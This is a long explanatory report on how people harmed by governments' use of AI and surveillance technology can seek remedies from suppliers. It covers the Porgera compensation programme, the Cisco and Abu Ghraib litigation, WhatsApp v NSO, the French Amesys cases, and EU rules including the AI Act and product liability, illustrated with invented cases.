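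Some companies publish more. Adidas issues summaries of outsiders' complaints about its suppliers' factories, and the palm oil trader Wilmar keeps a public log that names plantation companies and records where each case stands. Both companies have influence in these cases because they are buyers and can stop buying. In an AI supply chain the harm usually comes from the customer, so the supplier has to put pressure on whoever is paying it.

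NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone-hacking program Pegasus, said in a 2021 report that it had investigated misuse by government customers and had cut off five of them since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million. Its contracts require customers to hand over system logs when it investigates, so a supplier can get records of secret police work if it insists on them before the sale. But NSO did not name the customers, and many of the people whose phones those customers had hacked found out from outside researchers. The figures are NSO's own, from a time when it was fighting lawsuits.

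### Porgera: 119 packages and a better deal for eleven women

The most closely studied company programme for victims of serious violence was set up by Barrick Gold, a Canadian company that ran the Porgera gold mine in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Local women searched the mine's waste dumps for scraps of gold, and in 2011 Human Rights Watch documented that security guards at the mine had raped women they caught there. Barrick dismissed several guards and designed the programme to compensate the victims. It began taking claims in 2012 and was overseen by a separate association with well-known Papua New Guinean women on its board.

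A claimant went through roughly these steps:

1. She registered and told her story to the programme's staff.
2. They decided whether the account was credible and whether the attacker had worked for the mine. The standard of proof was lower than a court's.
3. The programme offered a package that could include cash, counselling, medical care, school fees and help to start a small business.
4. If she accepted, she signed an agreement not to sue the company over the assault.

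More than 200 women came forward, and 119 accepted a package. The cash came to a little over 20,000 kina each, about $8,000 at the time. Some women had found the first offers insulting because they consisted largely of training and goods for small businesses, and the programme then moved towards cash.

The waiver drew most of the criticism. It covered civil claims in any country, so a woman who signed gave up the chance to sue Barrick in North America, where damages might have been many times larger. Barrick made clear that claimants could still go to the police. It argued that a settlement has to end the claim, because otherwise the company would pay first and face a lawsuit afterwards. In 2013 the UN human rights office found that international standards do not forbid such waivers outright, but said that companies should avoid them as far as possible.

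Eleven women refused to sign, and EarthRights International, a legal charity, prepared to sue in the United States on their behalf. In 2015 Barrick settled with them, along with relatives of people killed at the mine. They received the programme's package and a further, confidential sum. Barrick then gave the 119 women who had already signed about 30,000 kina more each, which brought the cash each had received to roughly 50,000 kina. On these figures the programme paid the 119 women about 6 million kina in cash, a little over $2 million.

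The order of the payments is the most useful evidence in the case. The 119 women's injuries were the same before and after the settlement, and the programme had already valued their claims at 20,000 kina. The change was that other women had lawyers and could credibly threaten to sue. Barrick may have wanted to treat the two groups alike, but it did so only after the lawyers had obtained a larger payment.

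Two independent studies judged the programme differently. Human rights clinics at the Columbia and Harvard law schools interviewed many of the women and concluded in 2015 that the programme was seriously flawed in both design and practice. They found that claimants had little say in it and felt they had no real alternative to signing. The consultancy Enodo Rights, in a 2016 assessment commissioned by Barrick, rated the design more favourably and found the awards generous by local legal standards, but criticised the execution. Word got out about who had been paid, and some women lost their money to husbands or relatives, or suffered violence over it.

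Nobody knows how many women the guards attacked, so neither study could establish how many victims the programme missed, and its 119 packages can't be turned into a success rate. Women who feared their families would learn of the rape had good reason to stay away. The programme also excluded women whom police officers had assaulted and men whom guards had beaten. The amounts the two groups received can't be compared exactly while the eleven women's payment remains secret.

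Porgera was in some ways an easy case for a company programme. The attackers worked for the mine, the company could check its own employment records, and the women knew what had happened to them. None of this would be true for Nadia, the pharmacist in the invented case. She would be asking the integrator to pay for a detention that a border agency ordered based on a score she never saw. If the integrator offered her $5,000 for a waiver that covered everyone in the supply chain, she could lose her claim against the agency, which is probably her best one.

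### Where Nadia could write to an AI supplier

Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic all supply governments and accept some messages from the public. None of the six appears to run a procedure for people harmed by a government customer. Their existing channels fall into three groups, each of which serves other people.

**Abuse reports.** Microsoft, Google and Amazon let anyone report that a customer is using their clouds for fraud, spam or hacking. The forms ask for details such as an internet address, a time and a log entry, which Nadia could not supply because she has only a detention order. Amazon also invited people to report uses of Rekognition, its face recognition service, that infringe their rights, and promised to investigate. Robert Williams could have made such a report after his arrest in Detroit if the police had been using Amazon's software and he had known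 it. Amazon did not promise complainants an answer or compensation.

OpenAI has a form for reporting harmful content, and Anthropic has an email address. These channels work for someone who can show what the model wrote. The summary that described another woman's brother exists only in the border agency's files, so Nadia could describe the harm but not what the model wrote.

**Privacy requests.** European law and several American states give people rights over personal data that a company holds. These rights help most when the supplier decides how to use the data. Clearview AI, which built its own database of faces from the internet, has to handle privacy requests in some places. Palantir says it is not a data company and that its customers control what goes into its software. The GDPR similarly distinguishes an organisation that decides how to use data from one that processes it on instructions.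 A supplier of the second kind would normally pass Nadia's request to its customer, the agency that detained her.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that Microsoft, Anthropic and Palantir had similar warning signs and responded in three different ways. Anthropic, for instance, lost Pentagon work rather than lift two of its limits on military use. Such choices about customers may prevent harm, but they do nothing for people a customer has already harmed, and a company with strict limits may have no better complaint channel than one with loose limits.

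### Why suppliers say they cannot do more

Companies most often give confidentiality as their reason. Microsoft told Anadolu Agency in December 2026 that it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud, "for data protection reasons". This concern is legitimate, because hospitals, newspapers and dissidents also keep files on Azure, and a provider that opened files whenever somebody complained would endanger all of them.

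Microsoft's second review showed that a supplier can learn a lot about how a customer uses its services without reading the customer's files. The company cut off services to a government on the basis of bills, storage volumes, server locations, emails and requests for engineering help. Its first review used much the same sources. A supplier could run such a check on every security customer each year instead of waiting for a newspaper report, and Microsoft's plan for periodic reviews goes some way towards this.

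Classified work is harder to check. In its 2026 court dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it could not see what military users typed into Claude on the government's systems. No complaint procedure can change that after the sale. Before the sale, a supplier can ask for terms like NSO's, which require the customer to produce logs, or for an independent reviewer with a security clearance to read the records and report only whether the product had failed. A government may refuse and buy from a competitor. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's cloud contracts with Google and Amazon forbid the companies from cutting off the government for breaking their terms of service. If so, the companies gave up their main means of influence when they signed.

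Suppliers could also object that a member of an armed group might use an open channel to learn whether an army was watching him. To prevent this, a company could send every complainant the same reply, as the Data Protection Review Court does, and still repair its product, but complainants would again have no evidence to take to court.

Finally, suppliers point out that the customer made the decision, and that they can't release a prisoner or take a name off a list. They are right, and that is a good reason for the agency to pay first. But the integrator in Nadia's case could still accept a report that its program mixes up people with the same name, test the claim on invented records and warn every agency that uses the program, all without access to a secret file. This would cause the integrator some embarrassment, and perhaps give the next claimant evidence that it had known about the fault.

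That last risk may explain much of the silence. A company that logs complaints about wrongful detentions can no longer claim ignorance, and courts look for knowledge when they judge claims of complicity. Company lawyers therefore have some reason to prefer a channel that receives no complaints. At Porgera, the threat of a lawsuit instead led the company to pay more. Which effect is stronger for AI suppliers depends on whether the people harmed can realistically sue them.

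## Suing the supplier: Cisco and the Falun Gong plaintiffs

For decades, people persecuted by a foreign state with an American company's help could threaten to sue the company under a 1789 law. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed almost all of that threat in a case against Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of networking equipment.

The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999. They sued in 2011, alleging that Cisco had built much of the Golden Shield, the surveillance network the authorities used to find them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gives the fullest account of their allegations in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023).

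China could not build such a network alone at the time, so officials invited bids from Western companies. Cisco won design work in 2001. According to the complaint, its engineers in San Jose produced a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity that identified Falun Gong believers, and included new ones in regular software upgrades. The company helped link databases across the country, so that officers anywhere could open a profile with someone's address, relatives, contacts and past interrogations. It trained officers of the Communist Party unit that ran the persecution. In its brochures, it offered help with *douzheng*, the party's term for violent campaigns against its enemies.

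Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen said the network had led to their own or a relative's detention and torture. They had evidence of a kind that the families of al-Qaim and Minab lack. A former security agent had called the technology the "essential means" of managing information about three of them, and some of Cisco's own files mentioned the campaign. Cisco has denied the allegations, and no court tested them, because the case never got past the stage at which judges assume that everything in the complaint is true and ask whether the law would allow a claim.

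### What a supplier must do and know

The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law, but does not list the violations. It was hardly used for almost 200 years, until a New York court allowed a torture claim in 1980. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 is more specific. It lets a victim, American or foreign, claim damages from an individual who, with a foreign state's authority, "subjects" someone to torture. Because it covers individuals and not companies, the American plaintiff used it to sue two Cisco executives.

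The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture, not of committing it. The United Nations commentary describes aiding and abetting as knowingly giving help that has a substantial effect on the crime. The Ninth Circuit drew much the same test from war crimes trials since 1945.

Almost any kind of help can have a substantial effect, and judges consider everything the defendant did together. The court cited the Zyklon B case, in which a British tribunal convicted suppliers for selling the SS a gas normally used against lice. It also cited the case of Charles Taylor, the Liberian president who gave a rebel army in Sierra Leone weapons and satellite phones. Cisco argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully, but the judges replied that a lawful product with lawful uses can still be substantial help to a crime.

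Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a helper must be aware of a substantial likelihood that its help will assist a crime, but need not know exactly which crime. Years of press and State Department reports on the torture of Falun Gong members counted against Cisco on this point. Two other appeals courts had also required that the helper act for the purpose of bringing the crime about, so a company that sells to a torturer purely for profit might escape liability there. The Ninth Circuit thought the allegations against Cisco would probably meet either test, because the company had allegedly tailored its product to the persecution to win the contracts.

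This test applies to suppliers who help a persecutor, and selling a bad product is not enough to meet it. Nadia's integrator may have known that its program confused people with the same name, but it would also have to know that the border agency was likely to commit a grave wrong, such as large-scale arbitrary detention. A careless company selling to a normally lawful agency would rarely meet the test. The developer of a general-purpose model would be even less likely to meet it, unless it had trained the model to find members of a persecuted group.

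A district judge dismissed the case in 2014, and the appeal then waited while the Supreme Court decided other cases, leaving the plaintiffs without a hearing for nearly a decade, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*. The 1789 statute does not reach conduct abroad, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived the claim against Cisco under it because so much of the work had allegedly happened in San Jose. It also revived the claim against the executives under the 1991 act. One judge dissented in part because a ruling against Cisco would require an American court to find that the Chinese government had broken international law.

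### The majority's argument

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion for six of the nine Supreme Court justices in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) is about who may create a right to sue. It did not decide whether Cisco had helped anyone commit torture.

The 1789 statute gives courts power to hear certain cases but creates no right to bring one. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the court still let judges recognise a few new claims under the statute, provided that the international rule was clear and almost universally accepted and that allowing the claim was prudent. Barrett's opinion holds that no modern claim can meet the second condition, so the class of permissible new claims is "a null set". Since 2004 the court has ruled, in cases including *Egbert v. Boule*, which ended damages claims against Border Patrol agents, that judges must not create a right to sue if there is even one sound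 reason to think Congress might not want it. A suit over violations of international law always provides such a reason, because judges have to examine what a foreign state did, and that carries some risk to foreign relations even when the defendant is American.

The majority also pointed out that the Supreme Court had never created such a claim. It left in place claims for the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct (a state's promise to protect a traveller). If judges can't create a claim for torture, nobody can be liable under the statute for assisting it, so the case against Cisco failed.

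The claim against the executives failed because of the wording of the 1991 act. The majority read "subject" a person to torture as meaning to cause them to undergo it, whereas a helper may be several steps removed from the torture. Congress has written "aids and abets" into other laws but did not include it in this one. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan disagreed with the majority about the older statute but accepted this result, so the vote on the 1991 act was eight to one.

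### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Her best historical evidence is that in the 1790s Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general advised that foreigners could use the statute to sue over slaves abducted from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, and over the plunder of a British colony in Sierra Leone. None of these incidents involved an ambassador, a safe conduct or piracy. She argued that if judges may recognise those three claims, which Congress never wrote down, the majority needed a better reason for refusing a fourth.

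She wanted judges to weigh foreign-policy concerns case by case. Congress and several administrations had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the suit, although it had protested against an earlier one. Refusing foreigners a hearing can also damage relations, as the First Congress feared after assaults on diplomats. Her argument is persuasive about most of the history but less so about this case, because the executive branch had joined Cisco in asking the court to rule out aiding-and-abetting claims. The majority would say that judges are badly placed to tell a president what helps American diplomacy.

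She also doubted that the courts needed protecting. A study she cites found that people had filed only 300 suits under the statute by 2022. Courts dismissed 248 of them, and 52 succeeded. That success rate, about 17%, is low, but it is higher than a complainant's chance of reaching an agreement through a National Contact Point.

The statute helped plaintiffs mainly through settlements, which the majority acknowledged had sometimes run to millions of dollars. Yahoo is the closest parallel to an AI supplier. Two Chinese dissidents went to prison after the company gave records from their email accounts to the police. Their families sued under the statute, and Yahoo settled in 2007, although no court had ruled against it. It paid each family $3.2 million and put $17.3 million into a fund for other dissidents. A company in Yahoo's position today would have much less reason to settle.

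### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Within ten weeks, the ruling affected a second group of victims. CACI, a Virginia company, had supplied interrogators to the American army at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where soldiers abused detainees in 2003 and 2004. Three Iraqis sued in 2008, and their case survived more than 25 motions to dismiss. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and in cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Federal appeals court upholds USD42m verdict against CACI over abuse of detainees* (2026).

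In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the $42 million verdict against CACI. On 28 August the same judges withdrew that decision and ordered the case dismissed (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026). Only the two claims under the 1789 statute had remained by the time of the trial, so nothing else could support the verdict. The judges did not question the jury's findings.

The Iraqis had tried to fit their case under piracy, one of the three surviving claims. They argued that CACI resembled a pirate because it sought profit through cruelty, without a state's permission and in a place beyond any foreign government's control. The court had itself called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). In August one judge wrote separately that piracy is robbery at sea. On 30 November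 the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to a statement from their lawyers, the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). They would need at least some of the justices who decided *Cisco* to interpret their own piracy exception broadly.

L-3 Services, which had supplied interpreters in Iraq, had settled with 71 other former prisoners in 2012, paying them $5.28 million, or about $74,000 each. The three men who went to trial won nearly 190 times as much per person but later lost the entire award.

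### WhatsApp's judgment against NSO

The most successful recent lawsuit against a surveillance supplier relied on computer-hacking and contract law rather than human rights law. In 2019 NSO Group's Pegasus spyware attacked about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp's calling feature, including those of journalists, lawyers and activists. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in California that October for breaking federal and Californian computer-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

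NSO claimed a share of its government customers' immunity. American courts refused, because it was a private company and not a state. In December 2024 a judge found it liable, after also penalising it for failing to hand over Pegasus's source code properly. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the second figure that October to nine times the first, the most she thought the law allowed:

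$444,719 + 9 × $444,719 = $444,719 + $4,002,471 ≈ $4.4 million

She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed. The order is probably worth more than the money to the people NSO's customers target, since it would protect people who will never know they were at risk.

The compensation covered the time WhatsApp's engineers had spent responding to the attack. None of it was for the people whose messages NSO's customers had read, who were not parties to the case. Meta said it intended to give money to digital rights groups. WhatsApp also had evidence and money that individual victims usually lack. The attacks passed through its servers, so it knew when they had happened and which phones they had hit, and it could pay for years of litigation over NSO's records.

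Individuals who have sued NSO are still arguing over where they can bring their cases. Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, sued in Virginia over the surveillance of her phones. A judge dismissed her case because NSO had not aimed its conduct at Virginia, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2025. Journalists from El Faro, a news site in El Salvador, sued in California in 2022. A judge dismissed their case on the grounds that it should be heard abroad, but an appeals court revived it in July 2025. No individual is known to have won damages from NSO.

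An individual has won a court case against one of the states accused of using Pegasus. In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay the satirist Ghanem al-Masarir, who lives in Britain, a little over £3 million for hacking his phones and for an assault. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case, so he may struggle to collect the money.

### State law and the contractor's defence

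Three other routes to a supplier are still open on paper:

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| American state law | Anyone injured, if an American court has authority over the supplier | The supplier knowingly gave substantial help to a wrong such as false imprisonment, or was careless itself | Nothing from Cisco; L-3's settlement also covered ordinary injury claims |
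| French criminal complaint | Victims, and some human rights groups | The supplier knowingly made the crime easier | No reported payment |
| Claims linked to the EU's due diligence directive | Whoever each country's law allows | Usually fault, damage and a causal link | Nothing; the duties start in 2029 |

The Falun Gong plaintiffs are now pursuing the state-law claims in their original complaint, which accused Cisco of assault, battery and false imprisonment. The Supreme Court did not mention those claims. Back in the Ninth Circuit, the plaintiffs argue that the 1789 statute still gives federal courts power to hear them, because the victims are foreigners and the wrongs broke international law. Cisco replies that they raised this too late and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such cases. Both sides filed their arguments on 2 September 2026, according to the Transnational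 Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author supports the plaintiffs and finds it beyond obvious that the statute covers state claims. If he is wrong, the plaintiffs would have to go to a Californian court. They would then face disputes over time limits, since California usually allows two years for an assault claim, and over whether Californian or Chinese law governs an injury in China.

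State law covers carelessness, so someone like Nadia would not have to prove that the integrator knew it was helping to commit a crime. In *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, the law firm Jenner & Block also expects claimants to turn to state law.

A supplier to the American government can answer with the government contractor defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the father of a Marine pilot sued over a helicopter's escape hatch. The pilot had drowned because the hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor escapes state-law liability for a design if three things are true:

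- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence exists because suing the contractor would otherwise be a way of suing the government over its own choices. The first condition may be the hardest for an AI supplier to meet, because an agency that buys access to a general-purpose model has not specified how it should behave, and may not know. The third condition gives suppliers a useful reason to disclose faults, but it can be harsh on the person harmed. If the integrator had warned an American border agency about mixed-up names and the agency had bought the program anyway, the integrator might owe Nadia nothing, leaving her with whatever claim she had against the agency. The defence protects federal decisions, so a company that sold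 face recognition to Detroit's police would have little basis for using it.

Courts have given contractors wider protection in war. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. threw out state-law claims by other Abu Ghraib detainees against CACI and the interpreters' company, ruling that the contractors had worked as part of an army in combat. A contractor can also claim a share of the government's immunity. The March 2026 ruling for the Iraqis had limited this by requiring proof that the government specifically authorised the conduct, according to Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* (2026), but neither that ruling nor the verdict still stands. A contractor's defence ought to be weaker when it broke its instructions, because a judge can then condemn what it did without second-guessing the military.

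### The French cases

In France, victims can take part in a criminal investigation and claim compensation within it. Investigating judges can search a company's offices and question its managers at public expense, which gives victims access to evidence that the Falun Gong plaintiffs never obtained.

In October 2011 two human rights groups, FIDH and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, filed a complaint against Amesys, a French company. Amesys had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system called Eagle that could monitor internet traffic across the country. Libyans travelled to Paris to testify that interrogators had tortured them and confronted them with their own emails and messages. A second complaint in 2017 concerned Nexa Technologies, which had taken over the business and sold a newer system to Egypt.

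France's highest court made such cases easier in 2021, in proceedings against the cement company Lafarge over payments to armed groups in Syria. It ruled that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity without sharing the criminals' aims, if it knows of the crimes and its help makes them easier. That is close to the Ninth Circuit's test. The same year, judges charged Amesys with complicity in torture in Libya and Nexa with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt, along with several executives. In November 2022 an appeal court upheld the charges over Libya but cancelled those over Egypt, finding the evidence against Nexa insufficient. Selling a surveillance system to a repressive state was evidently not enough. The Libyan victims could describe interrogators reading their messages back to them, which links the product to the torture.

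Fifteen years after the first complaint, no conviction or payment has been reported.

### What is left of the European directive

The European Union came close to giving victims a civil claim designed for suing companies. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for and deal with human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. As first adopted, it would have made companies liable in every member state for harm caused by a deliberate or careless failure to carry out those duties.

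The EU revised the directive between February 2025 and February 2026, after companies and several governments complained of its cost. The revision removed the common liability rule and left liability to each country's law. It also raised the size threshold to more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Foreign companies face only the turnover test, applied to their sales within the EU. The duties now apply from July 2029. National regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the fines go to the state.

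A claimant will therefore depend on ordinary national law, and a European court will usually apply the law of the country where the harm happened. A Dutch judge, for example, could have to apply the law of the state that detained the claimant.

Even the directive's original version would have done little for Nadia, because it mainly covers a company's suppliers. After a sale, it covers only distribution, transport and storage, not what a customer does with the product. It suits cases like that of a clothing brand whose supplier runs a dangerous factory. But Unit 8200 was a customer of Microsoft, and the border agency is a customer of the integrator.

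## European law on AI decisions and its security exemptions

Three other European instruments are more relevant to a decision like Nadia's than the due diligence directive is. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and lets people complain about them and ask for explanations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim money from the maker of defective software.

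Another invented case shows how useful each one is. In March 2028 Tariq, an accountant from Amman, lands at an airport in an EU country. Facial recognition software at passport control compares his face with a watch list and matches him with a man wanted for fraud. Two guards look at the photographs, agree with the match and detain him. Three days later his fingerprints show that he is somebody else. He has lost a contract worth €8,000, and a doctor later diagnoses post-traumatic stress disorder. The border agency bought the software from a private company in January 2028.

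### What the AI Act gives Tariq

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count. These include software that identifies people at a border or assesses the security risk a traveller poses, so the list would cover Tariq's match and a score like Nadia's. It excludes gates that only check a traveller's face against their own passport photo. Someone wrongly stopped at such a gate could be held in a cell for just as long and have no right to an explanation under the Act.

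Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. For police and border systems, this is usually the national data protection authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but the Act gives Tariq no right to a ruling on his own case. EU privacy law is stronger here because it lets people go to court if the authority tells them nothing for three months. He should therefore make a privacy complaint as well, probably to the same office.

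Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, a person harmed by an AI-assisted state decision may have to go to a second regulator. If one company built both a general-purpose model and the product that runs on it, only the AI Office in the European Commission supervises that company, while national authorities still supervise the agency that uses the product. The AI Office can act on a complaint, inspect the company's premises and order it to keep its data and documents.

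The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out Tariq's own right to ask the border agency for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. He might learn that software had matched him with a photograph on a watch list, that two guards had agreed and that nobody took his fingerprints until the third day. The article does not require the agency to tell him the similarity score or the supplier's name.

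The right in Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms, explains that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions therefore take precedence. Those rules cover decisions made solely by a machine, although in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 is most useful for decision-support systems, because it applies even when a person formally decides.

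### The logs

The Act also comes closer than any other law in this field to requiring a traceability record. High-risk systems must record events automatically while they run. A system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features must log at least when someone used it, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. Its supplier and the agency using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

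If such a rule had bound the American military in 2024, Central Command could hardly have said it had "no way of knowing" whether software had chosen the target at al-Qaim. But the logs are for regulators, and the Act gives Tariq no right to see them. If his doctor makes the diagnosis eight months after the arrest, the agency may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

He could seek help from an equality body or another public body that protects fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments let these bodies obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the supplier or the agency for them where necessary. He would have trouble finding the supplier himself, because companies and agencies register police and border systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see.

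Two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. A government can drop this rule for police and border work if its law treats a second check as disproportionate. The check is useful, but in Tariq's case both guards made the same mistake after seeing the same match.

The EU's AI Act does not compensate people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. Companies that break its high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and each country decides whether to fine its public authorities. Lawmakers assumed that harmed people could already get compensation under other laws. Recital 170 of the Act states that existing laws "already provide effective remedies".

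The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that covers all 46 Council of Europe countries, gives anyone detained in breach of its rules an enforceable right to compensation. Tariq would have to show such a breach. If the match and the guards' check gave the guards reasonable suspicion, a court might find the detention lawful even though they had the wrong man.

### Which rules apply when

Much of this law has not yet taken effect. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

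| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category |
| Logs and human checks for the uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' high-risk systems already in service by then | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| AI in the EU's own large border databases, if in service before August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
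| Product Liability Directive | Products first marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Council of Europe treaty | Not yet in force |

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start to apply in December 2027. An agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but an agency with an older system may have until 2030 to comply. If Tariq's border agency had bought the same software in 2026 and not changed its design, it could probably refuse to explain his arrest in 2028.

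Until then, other EU law provides some protection. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger records, the Court of Justice noted that staff who reviewed automated matches in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five out of six wrong. It required a person to review each match and ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement.

### The Council of Europe treaty

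The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires states to make remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems. States must document systems that could significantly affect human rights, give affected people enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially influenced, and let them complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects someone's rights.

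This would help Tariq more than Article 86 in one respect, because the information must serve its purpose, and an explanation too vague for him to contest the decision would fall short. But a state must provide remedies only to the extent that its existing international obligations require them, and in a way that fits its own legal system. The treaty has no court, so Tariq would depend on his host country's law to put it into effect.

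By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member countries. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

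The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. The treaty may therefore add little to the existing duties of companies that sell software in the EU, and it would probably not extend those duties to systems that the Act excludes.

### Suing the maker of the software

Tariq's best claim against a company comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care, and its definition of a product now includes software. Member states had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country missed the deadline, Tariq could not rely on the directive itself against a company there.

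The maker of a component can also be liable, so a model's developer might have to pay if the integrator built a defective model into a border product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. When several companies are liable, Tariq can claim the whole amount from any of them. None of them can reduce it by blaming the guards, because a third party's mistake does not lessen the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

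The directive covers only some kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Detention is not on the list. Suppose Tariq paid €3,000 for therapy and lost €12,000 in earnings while he was too ill to work. He could claim both, because they result from his illness:

€3,000 + €12,000 = €15,000

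He may also get compensation for his suffering under national law. He could not claim for the €8,000 contract, which he lost because he was in a cell. Nadia would have no claim under the directive unless a doctor had diagnosed an injury.

He would also have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. Tariq presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the detention order and proof that he is not the wanted man.
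2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as test results and earlier complaints. The judge limits this to what is necessary and proportionate and can keep trade secrets confidential.
3. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it but the technology makes proof excessively difficult, Tariq need only show that a defect, or its link to his harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
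5. The company can try to disprove anything the court has presumed.

The AI Act can also help claimants here, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging.

The hardest question may be whether a false match is a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and every face recognition system makes some mistakes. If the company had advised customers to ignore similarity scores below 95% and the agency had accepted scores as low as 80%, the company could argue that its software had worked as described. Tariq could reply that the directive takes foreseeable use into account, and that a company selling to border agencies should expect some of them to lower the threshold.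 His claim would be stronger if tests showed that the software produced many more false matches for people who looked like him than the company had disclosed.

Even with a strong case, Tariq might not get the decisive records. The disclosure rule covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the defendant would be the company. The border agency has the watch list, the camera images and the guards' notes, so he would have to get those through national law or a claim against the state.

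The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of this gap. It covered claims based on fault, including carelessness. Courts could have ordered suppliers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, sometimes before a claim began. If a defendant had broken a duty of care, such as one in the AI Act, courts could in many cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's output. National law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, and the directive could have applied to claims against the state, so Tariq might have used it against the border agency over the detention itself. But the proposal relied on the AI Act's definition of high risk, so it would probably not have reached systems used only for security. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

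### A police database, an intelligence agency and an airstrike

Tariq's rights depend heavily on who used the software and why. In the table, the high-risk rules are assumed to be fully in force, and the software is the same in every case.

| What he or his family could use | Border agency | Police | Intelligence agency | Airstrike abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint | Yes | Yes | No | No |
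| AI Act explanation | Yes, unless another law restricts it | Often delayed or refused | No | No |
| Logs required by the AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Council of Europe treaty, once in force | Yes | Yes | Only if the state chooses | No |
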